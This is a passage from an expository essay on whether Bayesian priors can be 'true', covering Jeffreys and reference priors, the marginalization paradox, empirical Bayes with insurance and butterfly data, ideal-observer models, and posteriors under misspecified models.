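Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give equivalent priors on every scale. He used the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data are expected to distinguish a parameter value from its neighbours. For one flip, with x equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the log-likelihood is x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ). Its second derivative is −x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². The Fisher information is the average of this quantity with its sign reversed, and since x has an average of θ,

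I(θ) = θ/θ² + (1 − θ)/(1 − θ)² = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. For coin flips with heads probability θ, this gives θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2), the Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution. Ten flips multiply the information by ten, but the constant drops out when the prior is normalized, so the number of flips doesn't change the prior. A new parameter φ has information I(φ) = I(θ) (dθ/dφ)², so √I(φ) dφ = √I(θ) dθ. People who apply the rule to θ and people who apply it to θ² therefore assign the same probability to every event.

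However, the average runs over data that could have occurred, and these depend on the plan for the experiment. If flipping continues until the r-th head, the number of flips averages r/θ, and the information becomes

I(θ) = r/θ² + (r/θ − r)/(1 − θ)² = r/[θ²(1 − θ)]

If the experimenter plans to stop at the seventh head, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2). With this prior, seven heads in ten flips give a forecast of 0.667, compared with 0.682 if the plan was to flip ten times. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the forecast is 7.5/10.5, or 0.714.

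A true prior for the coin could not depend on the plan in this way. Berger accepts the dependence as "the price that has to be paid for objectivity". He thinks objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, such as a statistical model, and adds that the dependence usually has a tiny effect on the answers.

Jeffreys's rule can also give a different prior from Jaynes's method. Suppose that events occur at random with an unknown rate λ per hour. Jaynes imagines two observers whose watches run at different speeds and who are equally ignorant of the time scale. They should use the same prior, and only 1/λ keeps the same form when the unit of time changes. For a fixed period of observation, Jeffreys's rule gives λ^(−1/2). After three events in one hour, the expected number in the next hour is 3 under Jaynes's prior and 3.5 under Jeffreys's.

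Jeffreys's rule often does badly when there are several parameters. Jeffreys disliked its result for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and recommended a different prior. Berger and colleagues give an example with about a thousand categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. The rule's prior acts like half an observation in every category, and together these outweigh the three real observations. The probability that the next observation falls in either of the two occupied categories is then only 0.8%. Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several parameters where anyone has shown the rule to be satisfactory.

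### Reference priors

Bernardo's reference priors are designed to let the data contribute as much as possible. The information expected from an experiment is the KL divergence between posterior and prior, averaged over the data that the prior and model predict. For a single coin flip, the prior that maximises this quantity puts half its weight on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one, because one flip then reveals which coin it is. Bernardo's method therefore maximises the information expected from many repetitions of the whole experiment and takes the limit as the number of repetitions grows.

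For one parameter in a well-behaved model, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys's prior, so it depends on the stopping plan too. The reference method also works in some cases where Jeffreys's rule does not apply. For example, if observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the reference prior is 1/θ.

To derive a reference prior for several parameters, users must first rank them by importance, and the prior may depend on the ranking, as Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018) note in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*. In a normal model, the reference prior for learning about the mean μ differs from the one for learning about μ/σ, the mean divided by the standard deviation. Berger replies that the goal of the analysis is part of the frame of reference. This is reasonable for someone writing separate reports on μ and μ/σ, but a true joint distribution would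 contain a single prior, used for both questions. A forecaster who needs a predictive distribution for new data may also have no reason to rank one parameter above another.

### Improper priors and the marginalization paradox

Many of these priors, including 1/λ and 1/[θ(1 − θ)], are improper, which means that their total weight is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1. People can still multiply an improper prior by the likelihood and treat the product as a posterior if its total is finite. For example, after seven heads and three tails, the prior 1/[θ(1 − θ)] leads to a proper Beta(7,3) posterior.

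After ten heads and no tails, the integral of the prior times the likelihood is infinite, so there is no posterior. Cutting the prior off near 0 and 1 restores a forecast, but the forecast depends on where the cut is. Excluding values within 0.001 of either end gives a probability of 0.024 for tails on the next toss, while excluding only those within a millionth gives 0.009.

The usual defence of an improper prior is that it approximates proper ones. Berger and colleagues restrict the improper prior to larger and larger regions, and it is proper on each one. They cite a theorem that if the posterior from the improper prior has a finite total, then for any given data the posteriors from the restricted priors converge to it.

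The marginalization paradox casts doubt on this defence. Philip Dawid and Mervyn Stone discovered it in 1972, and *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) describes it with two Bayesians. One uses all the data and finds that the posterior for a parameter ζ depends only on a summary z. The other sees only z, whose distribution depends only on ζ. It seems that the second Bayesian should be able to reach the same posterior from some prior for ζ, but when the first has used an improper prior, there is often no such prior. This cannot happen with proper priors.

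In Berger's example, ζ is the correlation between two normal quantities and z is the sample correlation. One recommended prior leads to the paradox, although it produces intervals with exactly the right coverage. The reference prior for the correlation avoids the paradox. Berger concludes that strict coherence may be too much to ask of a method for communicating evidence. He also doubts that subjective Bayesians achieve it in practice, since experts may give one prior when asked about a parameter and another when asked to predict data. In a fuel-economy study with about 3,000 parameters, his team found that different engineers' priors hardly ever overlapped at first.

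Jaynes blamed the paradox on careless reasoning about infinite quantities and insisted that the two Bayesians had used different information. Wallstrom traces the dispute to the meaning of "limit", using an example of Stone's. Suppose x is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the improper prior is e^θ. The posterior is then centred on x + 1. Normal priors with mean n and variance n approximate e^θ more closely around zero as n grows, so for any fixed x their posteriors also approach x + 1. But someone with such a prior would expect x to be near n, where the posterior is centred very close to x.

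The approximation is therefore good only for data that this person hardly expects to see. If the person used it to forecast a second observation, the forecast would be one unit too high, and the expected loss from this error would approach 0.25 nats as n grows. The theorem that Berger and colleagues cite holds for fixed data, so it does not rule out such cases.

Wallstrom prefers a limit in which the error is averaged over the data each proper prior predicts. Using this limit removes the paradox, but he finds strong evidence that such limits rarely exist outside simple problems of location and scale. He considers the paradox a serious challenge to the objective Bayes of Jeffreys and Jaynes, because their priors for ignorance are typically improper.

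### Whether evidence fixes one rational credence

Even a rule without these technical faults would need an argument that it was the right one. Some philosophers, called permissivists, think that a body of evidence sometimes permits more than one rational credence, or degree of belief. Defenders of uniqueness deny this.

The main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If forecasts of 0.518 and 0.667 are both permissible after the same ten flips, a person who holds one of them might as well have picked it at random. Permissivists can reply that the choice does not look arbitrary to the person who made it, because that person expects any other forecast to do worse.

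The same reply could be used to defend some very strange priors, though. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky imagines someone born with a prior that gives a lottery ticket a 90% chance of winning. This person is coherent and sees no reason to change. Yudkowsky thinks that the vast majority of possible priors are probably wrong and that some are better than ours, but that we cannot know in advance which ones are better. He also concedes that someone who thought the universe "anti-Occamian" would recommend a method of calculation based on that belief. Such a person would reject rules that favour simplicity, such as the universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Our confidence in a rule therefore depends partly on what we already believe about the world.

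Jaynes's consistency requirement does not determine a unique prior. A community that used Beta(50,50) for every unfamiliar coin would satisfy it, since its members would always assign the same prior to the same information. So would a community that always used 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. To choose between these priors, Jaynes also has to judge which changes leave a problem equivalent, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

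The subjective position also has a problem, because people may not know what their priors are. Lopez-Wild, who broadly favours that position, observes that some statistical models require precise beliefs about every possible probability distribution on the real line, which nobody has. He suggests that people specify a procedure for listing the sequences of data that they would find very surprising, such as endless alternation of heads and tails. Such reasoning can narrow the choice to a set of compatible priors without singling out one.

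### Priors that depend on the likelihood

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, question whether a prior can be right by itself. In principle, a prior should express what people knew before the measurement, but Jeffreys's rule and reference priors start from a model of the measurement. Gelman et al. conclude that a probability distribution becomes a prior only when someone pairs it with a likelihood, and that people should judge the prior by the data the pair would generate.

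The main example is a survey of about 3,000 people in which the proportion of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls, and a 50% probability that the difference exceeds 8 points. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduces the best estimate from 8 points to 0.007 points.

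Switching to another scale, such as the log-odds, would make almost no difference. The problem is that the uniform prior makes large differences plausible and the data are too weak to correct it. The same prior would work well with the same number of people if the real differences were five points or more.

How much the choice of prior affects the forecast also depends on the data. If 40 of 75 coin flips land heads, the uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior give probabilities of 0.532 and 0.533 for heads on the next flip. If all 75 land heads, they give probabilities of 0.013 and 0.007 for tails, which differ by a factor of about two.

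This argument implies that the prior p\*(θ) cannot be true or false until someone specifies the likelihood p\*(x | θ), because θ has no meaning apart from the data that each of its values predicts. Gelman and colleagues do not require either to be true even then, since they regard both as approximations. They ask, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?", and many priors can meet that standard.

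### What a rule can do for a forecast

When people agree on a rule for the prior, a model, a stopping plan and the quantity of interest, they usually have one posterior predictive distribution as a common target, and they can measure how closely an approximation matches it. This is scientifically useful. Gelman and Hennig (2015) hold in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* that there is generally no unique "objective" analysis, and they would replace the word "objectivity" with virtues that include transparency and consensus. An agreed rule can serve both virtues even if its prior is not true.

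However, agreement on a target does not make it the best forecast of actual flips. The theorem about log loss averages over the distribution that the coins and flips really follow, and a rule for reasoning from ignorance contains no information about that distribution. For a coin from the Beta(50,50) mint, the true predictive probability of heads after seven heads in ten flips is 0.518. Every rule discussed here that lets the flips affect the forecast gives a value between 0.667 and 0.714. If one of these forecasts were correct, using another would add at most about 0.006 nats to the expected log loss, but at this mint each of them adds at least 0.047. Indifference between sequences gives a forecast of 0.5, which adds less than 0.001 nats, but only because most of the mint's coins are close to fair. Records of many coins from the mint would improve the forecast far more than a better rule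 would.

Jaynes could answer that 0.518 is the right forecast only for someone who knows about the mint, and that someone who doesn't know has a correct forecast of their own. But different rules give different forecasts for that person, and the differences can be large. If three observations fall in two of a thousand categories, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.5% that the next one will fall in either of those two. A prior that counts as one-thousandth of an observation per category gives 75%. Both priors treat all the categories alike, so that requirement cannot determine which prior to use.

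## Priors understood as frequencies in the world

A true prior, in the sense of a frequency, exists wherever some process draws the parameter from a real population. If somebody draws a coin at random from a mint's output, for example, anyone with enough records can check the prior, so nobody needs a rule of reasoning to find it.

### Parameters drawn from a real population

Genetics has some of the clearest cases. In mice, black coat colour is dominant over brown, so a black mouse may carry a hidden gene for brown. If both its parents were black carriers, the probability that it is a carrier too is 2/3. Suppose a breeder mates it with a brown mouse and gets seven black pups. A carrier would produce seven black pups with probability (1/2)⁷, or 1/128, and a non-carrier always would. The posterior probability that the mouse is a carrier is therefore

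(2/3 × 1/128) / (2/3 × 1/128 + 1/3) = 1/65

The predictive probability that the next pup is brown is half of this, or 1/130. A breeder who repeated the experiment with enough mice would see about that frequency. The prior and the likelihood come from the same physical process, in which each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random.

Some priors in medicine and astronomy are also frequencies. In *Objective Bayesian Statistical Inference*, Berger (2005) considers a test for a disease, where the prior is the proportion of the population that has it. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Someone who tests positive then has a 50% chance of having the disease if one person in ten has it, and a 90% chance if half the population does.

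Berger's other example is the distance s to a pulsating star. If such stars were spread evenly through space, the number at distance s would be proportional to s², because the volume of a thin shell of that radius is. His team used partly subjective knowledge of the galaxy's flatness to correct this.

Even opponents of Bayesian methods accepted priors of this kind. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who granted in 1956 that valid prior probabilities exist in some cases. Fisher added that more often, especially with rival scientific theories, "nothing of the kind can be claimed". The theories that scientists compare were not drawn from any known population.

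### Egon Pearson's survey of events

Laplace had assumed that, for events in general, every probability between 0 and 1 occurs equally often. In 1925 the statistician Egon Pearson treated this as a claim about the world and tested it. He collected 12,448 different events and recorded how often each occurred in one sample of 20 trials and another of 15. Fisher, in *Bayes' Theorem and the Fourfold Table*, reviewed the results and tabulated them by the number of successes in both samples together. His table stops at 17 successes out of 35, so it evidently counts whichever outcome was rarer. The counts can be compared with what two standard priors would have produced:

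| Times the rarer outcome occurred in 35 trials | Events observed | Expected from a uniform prior | Expected from Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 | 692 | 2,366 |
| 1–5 | 3,929 | 3,458 | 4,202 |
| 6–11 | 4,103 | 4,149 | 3,149 |
| 12–17 | 3,636 | 4,149 | 2,732 |

Pearson's events had probabilities near 0 or 1 more often than Laplace's assumption implies. Berger says that Pearson recommended something close to Jeffreys's prior, Beta(1/2,1/2). Fisher's counts lean that way but are much closer to the uniform prior. Jeffreys's prior would have produced three times as many events in which one outcome never occurred. A symmetric Beta prior with the same average spread as the counts is roughly Beta(0.86,0.86), which gives a forecast of 0.671 for a coin with seven heads in ten flips.

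Fisher thought the survey would change nobody's mind. Supporters of Laplace could add suitably chosen events until the distribution was even. Opponents would reply that the distribution necessarily depended on which events Pearson chose, and that the population of events in general "has no definable objective reality". Fisher also used the data to check the likelihood. The two samples for each event agreed slightly better than independent random sampling would predict. The difference was statistically significant, so even the binomial model was only approximately true.

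By the mid-1920s, few of Pearson's colleagues were looking for a true prior. In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Pearson later recalled a tradition from that time that prior probabilities should somehow enter a solution as numbers, but he thought that statisticians were perhaps paying it only lip service.

### Empirical Bayes

Pearson's method works better with a narrower population than "events in general". A motor insurer, for example, covers thousands of drivers who differ in how often they make claims. Suppose each driver has a fixed claim rate θ, the rates have a density g(θ) across the insurer's drivers, and the number of claims a driver makes in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events. The insurer never observes θ or g, but it wants to forecast how many claims a driver who made x claims this year will make next year.

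In the 1950s Herbert Robbins found a way to do this, and he named the approach empirical Bayes. The proportion of drivers who make x claims is

f(x) = ∫ [e^(−θ) θ^x / x!] g(θ) dθ

By Bayes' rule, the average rate among drivers who made x claims is

E(θ | x) = ∫ θ [e^(−θ) θ^x / x!] g(θ) dθ / f(x)

Since θ × θ^x / x! equals (x + 1) × θ^(x+1) / (x + 1)!, the integral in the numerator is (x + 1) f(x + 1). This gives Robbins's formula:

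E(θ | x) = (x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x)

The unknown prior g no longer appears, and the insurer can estimate f by counting drivers. The table below shows the claims for one European insurer's 9,461 policyholders. The last row gives the forecasts from a different method, which assumes that g belongs to the gamma family and chooses the member that best fits the counts.

| Claims this year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
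|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 7,840 | 1,317 | 239 | 42 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Next year's claims, Robbins | 0.168 | 0.363 | 0.527 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 6.00 | 1.75 | – |
| Next year's claims, gamma | 0.164 | 0.398 | 0.633 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.57 | – |

For a driver with no claims, the formula gives 1 × 1,317/7,840, or 0.168. For a driver with three claims, it gives 4 × 14/42, or 1.33. Someone who knew nothing about other drivers and used Jaynes's or Jeffreys's ignorance prior would expect 3 or 3.5 claims, respectively, from the driver with three. Both estimates in the table are far lower, because most drivers rarely make claims and three in one year is usually bad luck. The estimate of 6.00 for drivers with five claims is mostly noise, since it depends on two groups of four drivers each.

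The same counts can give a predictive probability. The proportion of drivers who make no claim this year or next is ∫ e^(−2θ) g(θ) dθ, if their rates stay the same. Writing one factor of e^(−θ) as 1 − θ + θ²/2! − … turns this into

f(0) − f(1) + f(2) − f(3) + …

which comes to 6,733/9,461. Dividing by f(0) gives a probability of 0.859 that a driver with no claims this year makes none next year. The gamma prior gives 0.863, whereas Jeffreys's prior gives 0.707. If 0.859 is correct, using Jeffreys's prior adds 0.064 nats to the expected log loss when forecasting whether such a driver will claim.

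The naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and asked how many new species another year would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. A similar series gives an estimate of about 45 new species, with a standard error of 11. For forecasts more than two years ahead, the series becomes unstable, and the forecast depends on an assumed shape for g. So even with a real population, a sample may support some forecasts and not others.

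### Why one parameter is not enough

The insurer can estimate the population because its records contain 9,461 draws from it. A single customer would provide only one draw from g, observed with error, and no analysis can recover the spread of a population from that. If that customer had made three claims, the estimates in Robbins's formula would be 1 for f(3) and 0 for f(4), so the forecast would be no claims. Fitting the prior by maximum likelihood would put all its weight on a rate of exactly 3.

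The number of observations per parameter matters too. Stigler describes a large jar of coins that may all be fair, or may all be biased with an average chance of heads of 1/2. If someone tosses each coin only once, the two possibilities produce the same data, however many coins there are. Yet they give different forecasts for a second toss. A coin that has landed heads will land heads again with probability 0.5 if every coin is fair, and with probability 1 if half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Tossing each coin twice would distinguish the two possibilities.

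With enough cases, an estimated prior can be almost as good as the real one. In *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, Efron (2019) simulates 1,500 unknown values, each measured once with an error variance of 1. Using the raw measurements as estimates gives an average squared error of 1. Somebody who knew the list of true values, but not which measurement belonged to which value, could use that list as the prior and reduce the error to 0.563. Estimating the list from the measurements gives 0.571. With only 150 values, the error from the estimated list would be about 0.64.

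This reduction in total error does not require the values to have been drawn at random. Efron points out that an actuary who cared only about the total error would still benefit even if some values were rates of traffic accidents and others were rates of flood damage. But a statement about one particular case requires taking the estimated prior seriously as a description of where that case came from, and then "we wouldn't want to mix traffic accidents with flood claims".

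Some Bayesians do not regard empirical Bayes as Bayesian. *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference* (Gelman, Robert and Rousseau, 2018) cites it as proof that using priors and posteriors does not make an inference Bayesian. The insurer uses this year's claims both to estimate the prior and to update it, then treats the estimate as known. A full Bayesian analysis would put a further prior on g. With thousands of drivers, this hardly changes the forecasts. For the further prior to be a frequency too, the insurer would need a population of insurers.

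### Ideal observers in perception research

Perception researchers apply the frequency reading to the senses. They compare people or animals with an "ideal observer", which optimally combines a noisy measurement with a prior. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* (Manning, Naecker and colleagues, 2023) describes this prior as the relative frequency of events in the world.

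Suppose that the fruit on a tree has normally distributed widths, with mean ν and standard deviation γ, and that a glance gives a measurement m with a normal error of standard deviation σ. The ideal observer's estimate is

αm + (1 − α)ν, where α = γ² / (γ² + σ²)

If the widths average 6 cm and both standard deviations are 1 cm, α is 0.5, and a fruit that looks 8 cm wide gets an estimate of 7 cm. In poor light, with σ equal to 2 cm, α falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 6.4 cm. Using the prior that matches the environment makes estimates of unusually large fruit too low on average, but it is optimal in the sense that it minimises the average squared error over all the fruit on the tree. In good light, that error is 0.5 cm², compared with 1 cm² for the raw measurements. An observer who wrongly believed that the mean was 7 cm would have an average squared error of 0.75 cm².

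Researchers cannot observe a person's prior directly, so they infer it from biases in the person's judgements. Manning and colleagues warn that without constraints on the shape of the prior, Bayesian models can explain any bias. A prior measured from the environment, such as one for the orientation of edges taken from photographs, has no free parameters to adjust to people's answers, so the answers can refute it.

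### Feldman's objections

Jacob Feldman, the cognitive scientist who denies that a true prior has any role in traditional Bayesian philosophy, also has a mathematical objection. In *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?*, he argues that even if true probabilities existed, there would be no objective way to tell what they are. He uses a structure he calls the observer lattice to argue that observers who condition on different information will inevitably have different probability estimates, and that no general procedure can determine which estimate is right.

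In the orchard, one observer might know only which tree a fruit came from, and another only the month. Each could hold a prior that exactly matches the frequencies for what they know, and the priors would differ. An observer who knew both the tree and the month would have an average log loss no higher than either of theirs, because extra information cannot raise the average loss of someone who uses the true frequencies. Some observers can therefore be ranked by how much they know, but the less informed ones are not wrong. The ranking also doesn't single out one level of knowledge as the right one for defining the prior, because an observer who knew the width of every fruit would need no prior.

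Feldman also objects to the advice that observers should tune their priors to the frequencies they encounter. He argues that this leads to overfitting, where the prior matches the accidents of a sample as well as the lasting features of the environment. An overfitted prior performs poorly when the observer meets the same environment again. Whenever the environment is uncertain, he recommends biasing the prior away from the observed frequencies and towards simpler distributions with higher entropy.

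If an animal had eaten ten berries of a new kind without harm and matched its prior to this experience, it would give poison a probability of zero. No later evidence could change that, and the first poisonous berry would bring an infinite log loss. Adding one imaginary safe berry and one imaginary poisonous berry to the count raises the probability of poison to 1/12. The resulting distribution is closer to an even split and therefore has more entropy.

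The size of the benefit depends on the environment and on the measure of error. If 70% of the berries are harmless, an estimate of that proportion from ten berries has an average squared error of 0.021 using the raw frequency and 0.016 with the two imaginary berries added. If 95% are harmless, the raw frequency does better, with an error of 0.005 against 0.009. Under squared error, the imaginary berries help only when the true proportion is between about 14% and 86%. Under log loss, they help unless every berry is of the same kind. How far to move towards higher entropy therefore depends on which environments are likely, which is itself a question about a prior.

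*Playing it safe*, a paper on how populations of organisms hedge their bets, reaches a similar conclusion for a wide class of probability distributions. Organisms with limited information should favour models of the environment that are easier to infer from few observations. Its main example is bacteria in an environment that usually supports growth but occasionally contains an antibiotic. The population benefits from keeping some slow-growing resistant cells, which in wild *E. coli* number between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand.

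Defenders of ideal observers can accept all of this. Their benchmark prior is the frequency in the environment, whereas Feldman warns against copying frequencies from a limited sample. Overfitting is a fault only because future encounters follow different frequencies from those in the sample. When a higher-entropy prior works better, it is because that prior is closer, on average, to the real frequencies. The overfitting argument is therefore a good reason not to copy a small sample, but it presupposes that the environment has frequencies worth approximating.

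Another reply comes from a published commentary on the paper *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*, which suggests that if the brain optimises its priors by interacting with its environment, those priors are arguably not subjective. This may explain how an animal came to have its prior, but it does not show that the prior is accurate. The animal that ate ten harmless berries also got its prior from its environment. Natural selection draws on a far larger sample, though much of it came from environments that no longer exist. This problem appears in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, where the prediction that priors should reflect the statistics of the sensory world is followed by the parenthetical question "on which time-scale?"

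### The choice of population

Most things belong to many populations. The coin found in the street is one of all coins in circulation, and it might also be one of those from a particular mint or one of those that magicians use in tricks. The table below lists invented frequencies for each population and the forecast after seven heads in ten flips. The last column gives the probability of that particular sequence of flips under each population's frequencies.

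| Population | Chances of heads in it | Forecast of heads | Probability of the ten flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coins in circulation | Beta(500,500) | 0.502 | 0.00098 |
| Coins from one mint | Beta(50,50) | 0.518 | 0.00100 |
| Coins used in tricks | Half have 0.8, half have 0.2 | 0.798 | 0.00084 |

Each of the three priors can be true of its own population, and the same coin can belong to all three populations. The flips do little to help choose between the priors, because the observed sequence is about equally probable under each. But the choice matters, because for a coin drawn at random from those used in tricks, a forecast of 0.502 would add 0.188 nats to the expected log loss, about four times as much as a uniform prior would add for a coin from the mint.

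A common suggestion is to use the narrowest population for which there are good records. Trick coins from this mint are a narrower population than either trick coins or the mint's coins, but there may be no records of them. Narrowing further eventually leaves only the coin itself, whose chance of heads is what we want to estimate. If there are records for the mint's coins and for trick coins in general, but not for trick coins from this mint, the suggestion also does not settle which of the two populations to use.

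Efron calls this the question of relevance, meaning which cases an analysis can legitimately combine. A simulation with eighteen baseball players shows the error a poor choice can cause. It compared each player's raw batting average over 90 turns at bat with an estimate pulled towards the group average. The pulled estimates were more accurate for fourteen players, but for Roberto Clemente, whose true average was 0.346, they were too low in all 1,000 runs. A fan who knew he had led the league over several previous years would not have grouped him with ordinary hitters.

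Sometimes the way a case was selected determines which population is relevant. When someone draws a coin blindly from a box, the relevant population is the coins in the box, even though each coin also belongs to other populations. The same applies to neural networks trained on simulated tasks, where the programmer's code draws the parameters and so defines the population. For the street coin, the relevant process is how it came to be dropped and found, so the natural population is coins that people find in streets. Nobody has records of those coins' chances of heads, and a finder who picked this one up because it looked odd would need records of odd-looking coins instead.

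## What happens when no model in the set is true

Good records of odd-looking coins would supply a prior for the coin found in the street, but the forecast would still depend on the likelihood. Fisher found that the usual assumption of independent trials with a constant chance of success was only approximately true of Pearson's events, and real data often depart much further from the models people fit to them. If a model is misspecified, none of its members is the data-generating distribution, and a better prior can only move weight from one wrong member to another.

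### Closed, complete and open sets of models

Statisticians describe these situations with three terms from *Bayesian Theory*, a 1994 textbook by José-Miguel Bernardo and Adrian Smith. The M in each term stands for the list of candidate models. The definitions below follow *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017). The last column adds what a "true posterior" could mean in each case.

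| Setting | Where the true model is | What "true posterior" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| M-closed | On the list, but nobody knows which one it is | The probability that each candidate is the true one, given a true prior over the candidates |
| M-complete | Off the list, but available in principle for comparison | The posterior under that fuller model, which the candidates only approximate |
| M-open | Off the list, and nobody can write it down | Nothing useful, since every candidate has probability zero |

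Even in the M-closed case, where the true model is on the list, the prior may still be wrong. Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate's forecast by the candidate's posterior probability. Yao and colleagues call this method optimal "if the prior is correct", which follows from applying the theorem about log loss with the choice of model as one more unknown.

The averaging is also sensitive to details of the prior that hardly matter within a single model. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is normal with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate of the parameter, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the standard software nevertheless assumes the M-closed case and uses a non-informative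 prior over the models by default.

The M-complete case is ambiguous because Yao and colleagues call the model outside the list both the "true model" and the "actual belief model", and these need not be the same. For a subjective Bayesian, the model outside the list can be a large, unwieldy one that expresses everything the person thinks, and the true posterior is then what that person would believe after doing the full calculation.

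In the M-open case, Bayes' rule still gives the candidate models weights that add up to 1. These weights cannot be the probabilities that the models are true, because the analyst knows that none of the models is true.

### How a posterior becomes certain of a wrong answer

Suppose that each observation has an even chance of coming from a normal distribution centred on −2 or from one centred on +2, both with variance 1. An analyst who does not know this uses a single normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. The likelihood of n observations is proportional to

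exp[ −½ Σ (xᵢ − θ)² ]

and the sum in the exponent splits into two parts, where x̄ is the average of the observations:

Σ (xᵢ − θ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − θ)²

The first part measures how spread out the data are. It does not contain θ, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total, which removes all the evidence that there are two clusters. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean x̄ and variance 1/n.

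Individual observations show why the posterior settles between the clusters. An observation at +2 favours θ = 2 over θ = 0 by a factor of 7.4, but one at −2 favours θ = 0 over θ = 2 by a factor of 403. A pair with one at each point therefore favours θ = 0 by a factor of 55, and ten such pairs by more than 10¹⁷.

After 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 100 observations from this source actually varies with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the posterior is overconfident even about the mean. As the data accumulate, the forecast approaches a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 1:

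| Point | Density of the data-generating distribution | Density of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.200 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| +2 | 0.200 | 0.054 |

The forecast has 7.4 times as much density at 0 as at either cluster, although observations are rarer near 0. Its expected log loss is 3.42 nats per observation. The data-generating distribution would have an expected loss of 2.05, and more data will not remove the difference of 1.37.

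Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general result. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior is approximately proportional to

p(θ) exp{ −n [d(θ) − d\*] }

where d(θ) is the KL divergence per observation from the data-generating distribution to the member θ, and d\* is the lowest value that any member achieves. In the example, d(θ) is 1.37 + θ²/2, so the exponent is −nθ²/2. The prior enters only once, while the exponential factor shrinks with every observation. Any prior with some density around 0 therefore leads to the same forecast in the end.

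A prior can be correct as a frequency and still lead to bad forecasts. Suppose the analyst puts half the prior weight on θ = −2 and half on θ = 2, and each mean does generate half of the data. The forecast for the first observation is then exactly right. But under the likelihood, every observation has the same mean. After a single observation at +2, the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1 in favour of θ = 2, and the forecast gives almost no weight to the cluster that will produce half of the remaining data. The two values are equally far from the data-generating distribution, so the posterior never settles on either. Gelman and Shalizi cite a 1966 result by Berk that a posterior can alternate between such values forever.

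A similar mistake can be almost harmless. In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, an exchange with Gelman, Richard Artner describes a bag of three dice with 1s on one, two and three faces respectively. If somebody draws a new die for every roll, the probability of a 1 is always 1/3. An analyst who thinks the same die is rolled every time will put the probability of another 1 at 0.389 after seeing one 1. But the posterior gradually concentrates on the die with two 1s, so the forecast approaches the correct value of 1/3.

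Even so, growing confidence in the best-fitting parameter value is often the wrong response to data that no value can explain. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the universe's expansion rate, where the standard cosmological model's prediction conflicts with some measurements. More of the same measurements would narrow the posterior without making physicists any surer that the model was right.

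### Models as candidates to be tested

Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, assumes that people who write down a model and a prior know that both are "fictional candidates". The data come from an unknown source, which consists of a distribution q that produces the observations and a distribution Q over the possible forms of q. He argues from de Finetti's theorem that anyone who uses a model of this kind is already committed to such a source. A model and prior that happened to match q and Q would have the lowest average loss. Since nobody can know whether they match, Watanabe looks for tests that require no knowledge of the source.

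Watanabe contrasts small and large worlds on his web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty*. In a small world, analysts must believe that their model is the same as the unknown source. He attributes this premise to the Bayesians of the 1920s to 1950s and calls it "fatally intolerant". In a large world the two can differ, and the posterior is only "virtual or formal" because it comes from a model that is probably wrong. Watanabe lets analysts regard the source either as a scientific assumption about the world or as a concept in their own minds. The mathematics is the same either way, but he thinks the tests have an objective scientific meaning only if the source is real.

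Q has the role of a true prior in this scheme. The tests measure how well a candidate forecasts data from the one q that produced the sample, rather than estimating Q. This is sensible, since a single sample provides little evidence about Q.

Gelman and Shalizi reach a similar position from applied work in social science. Most statisticians do not believe that their models are true, so their prior degree of belief in the whole set of candidate models is "not 1 but 0". A prior therefore cannot describe their beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi compare the prior to the penalties that other statisticians add to a regression to stabilize its estimates, and regard it as a part of the model that statisticians can test against data. They see no need for the unique correct prior that Jaynes sought.

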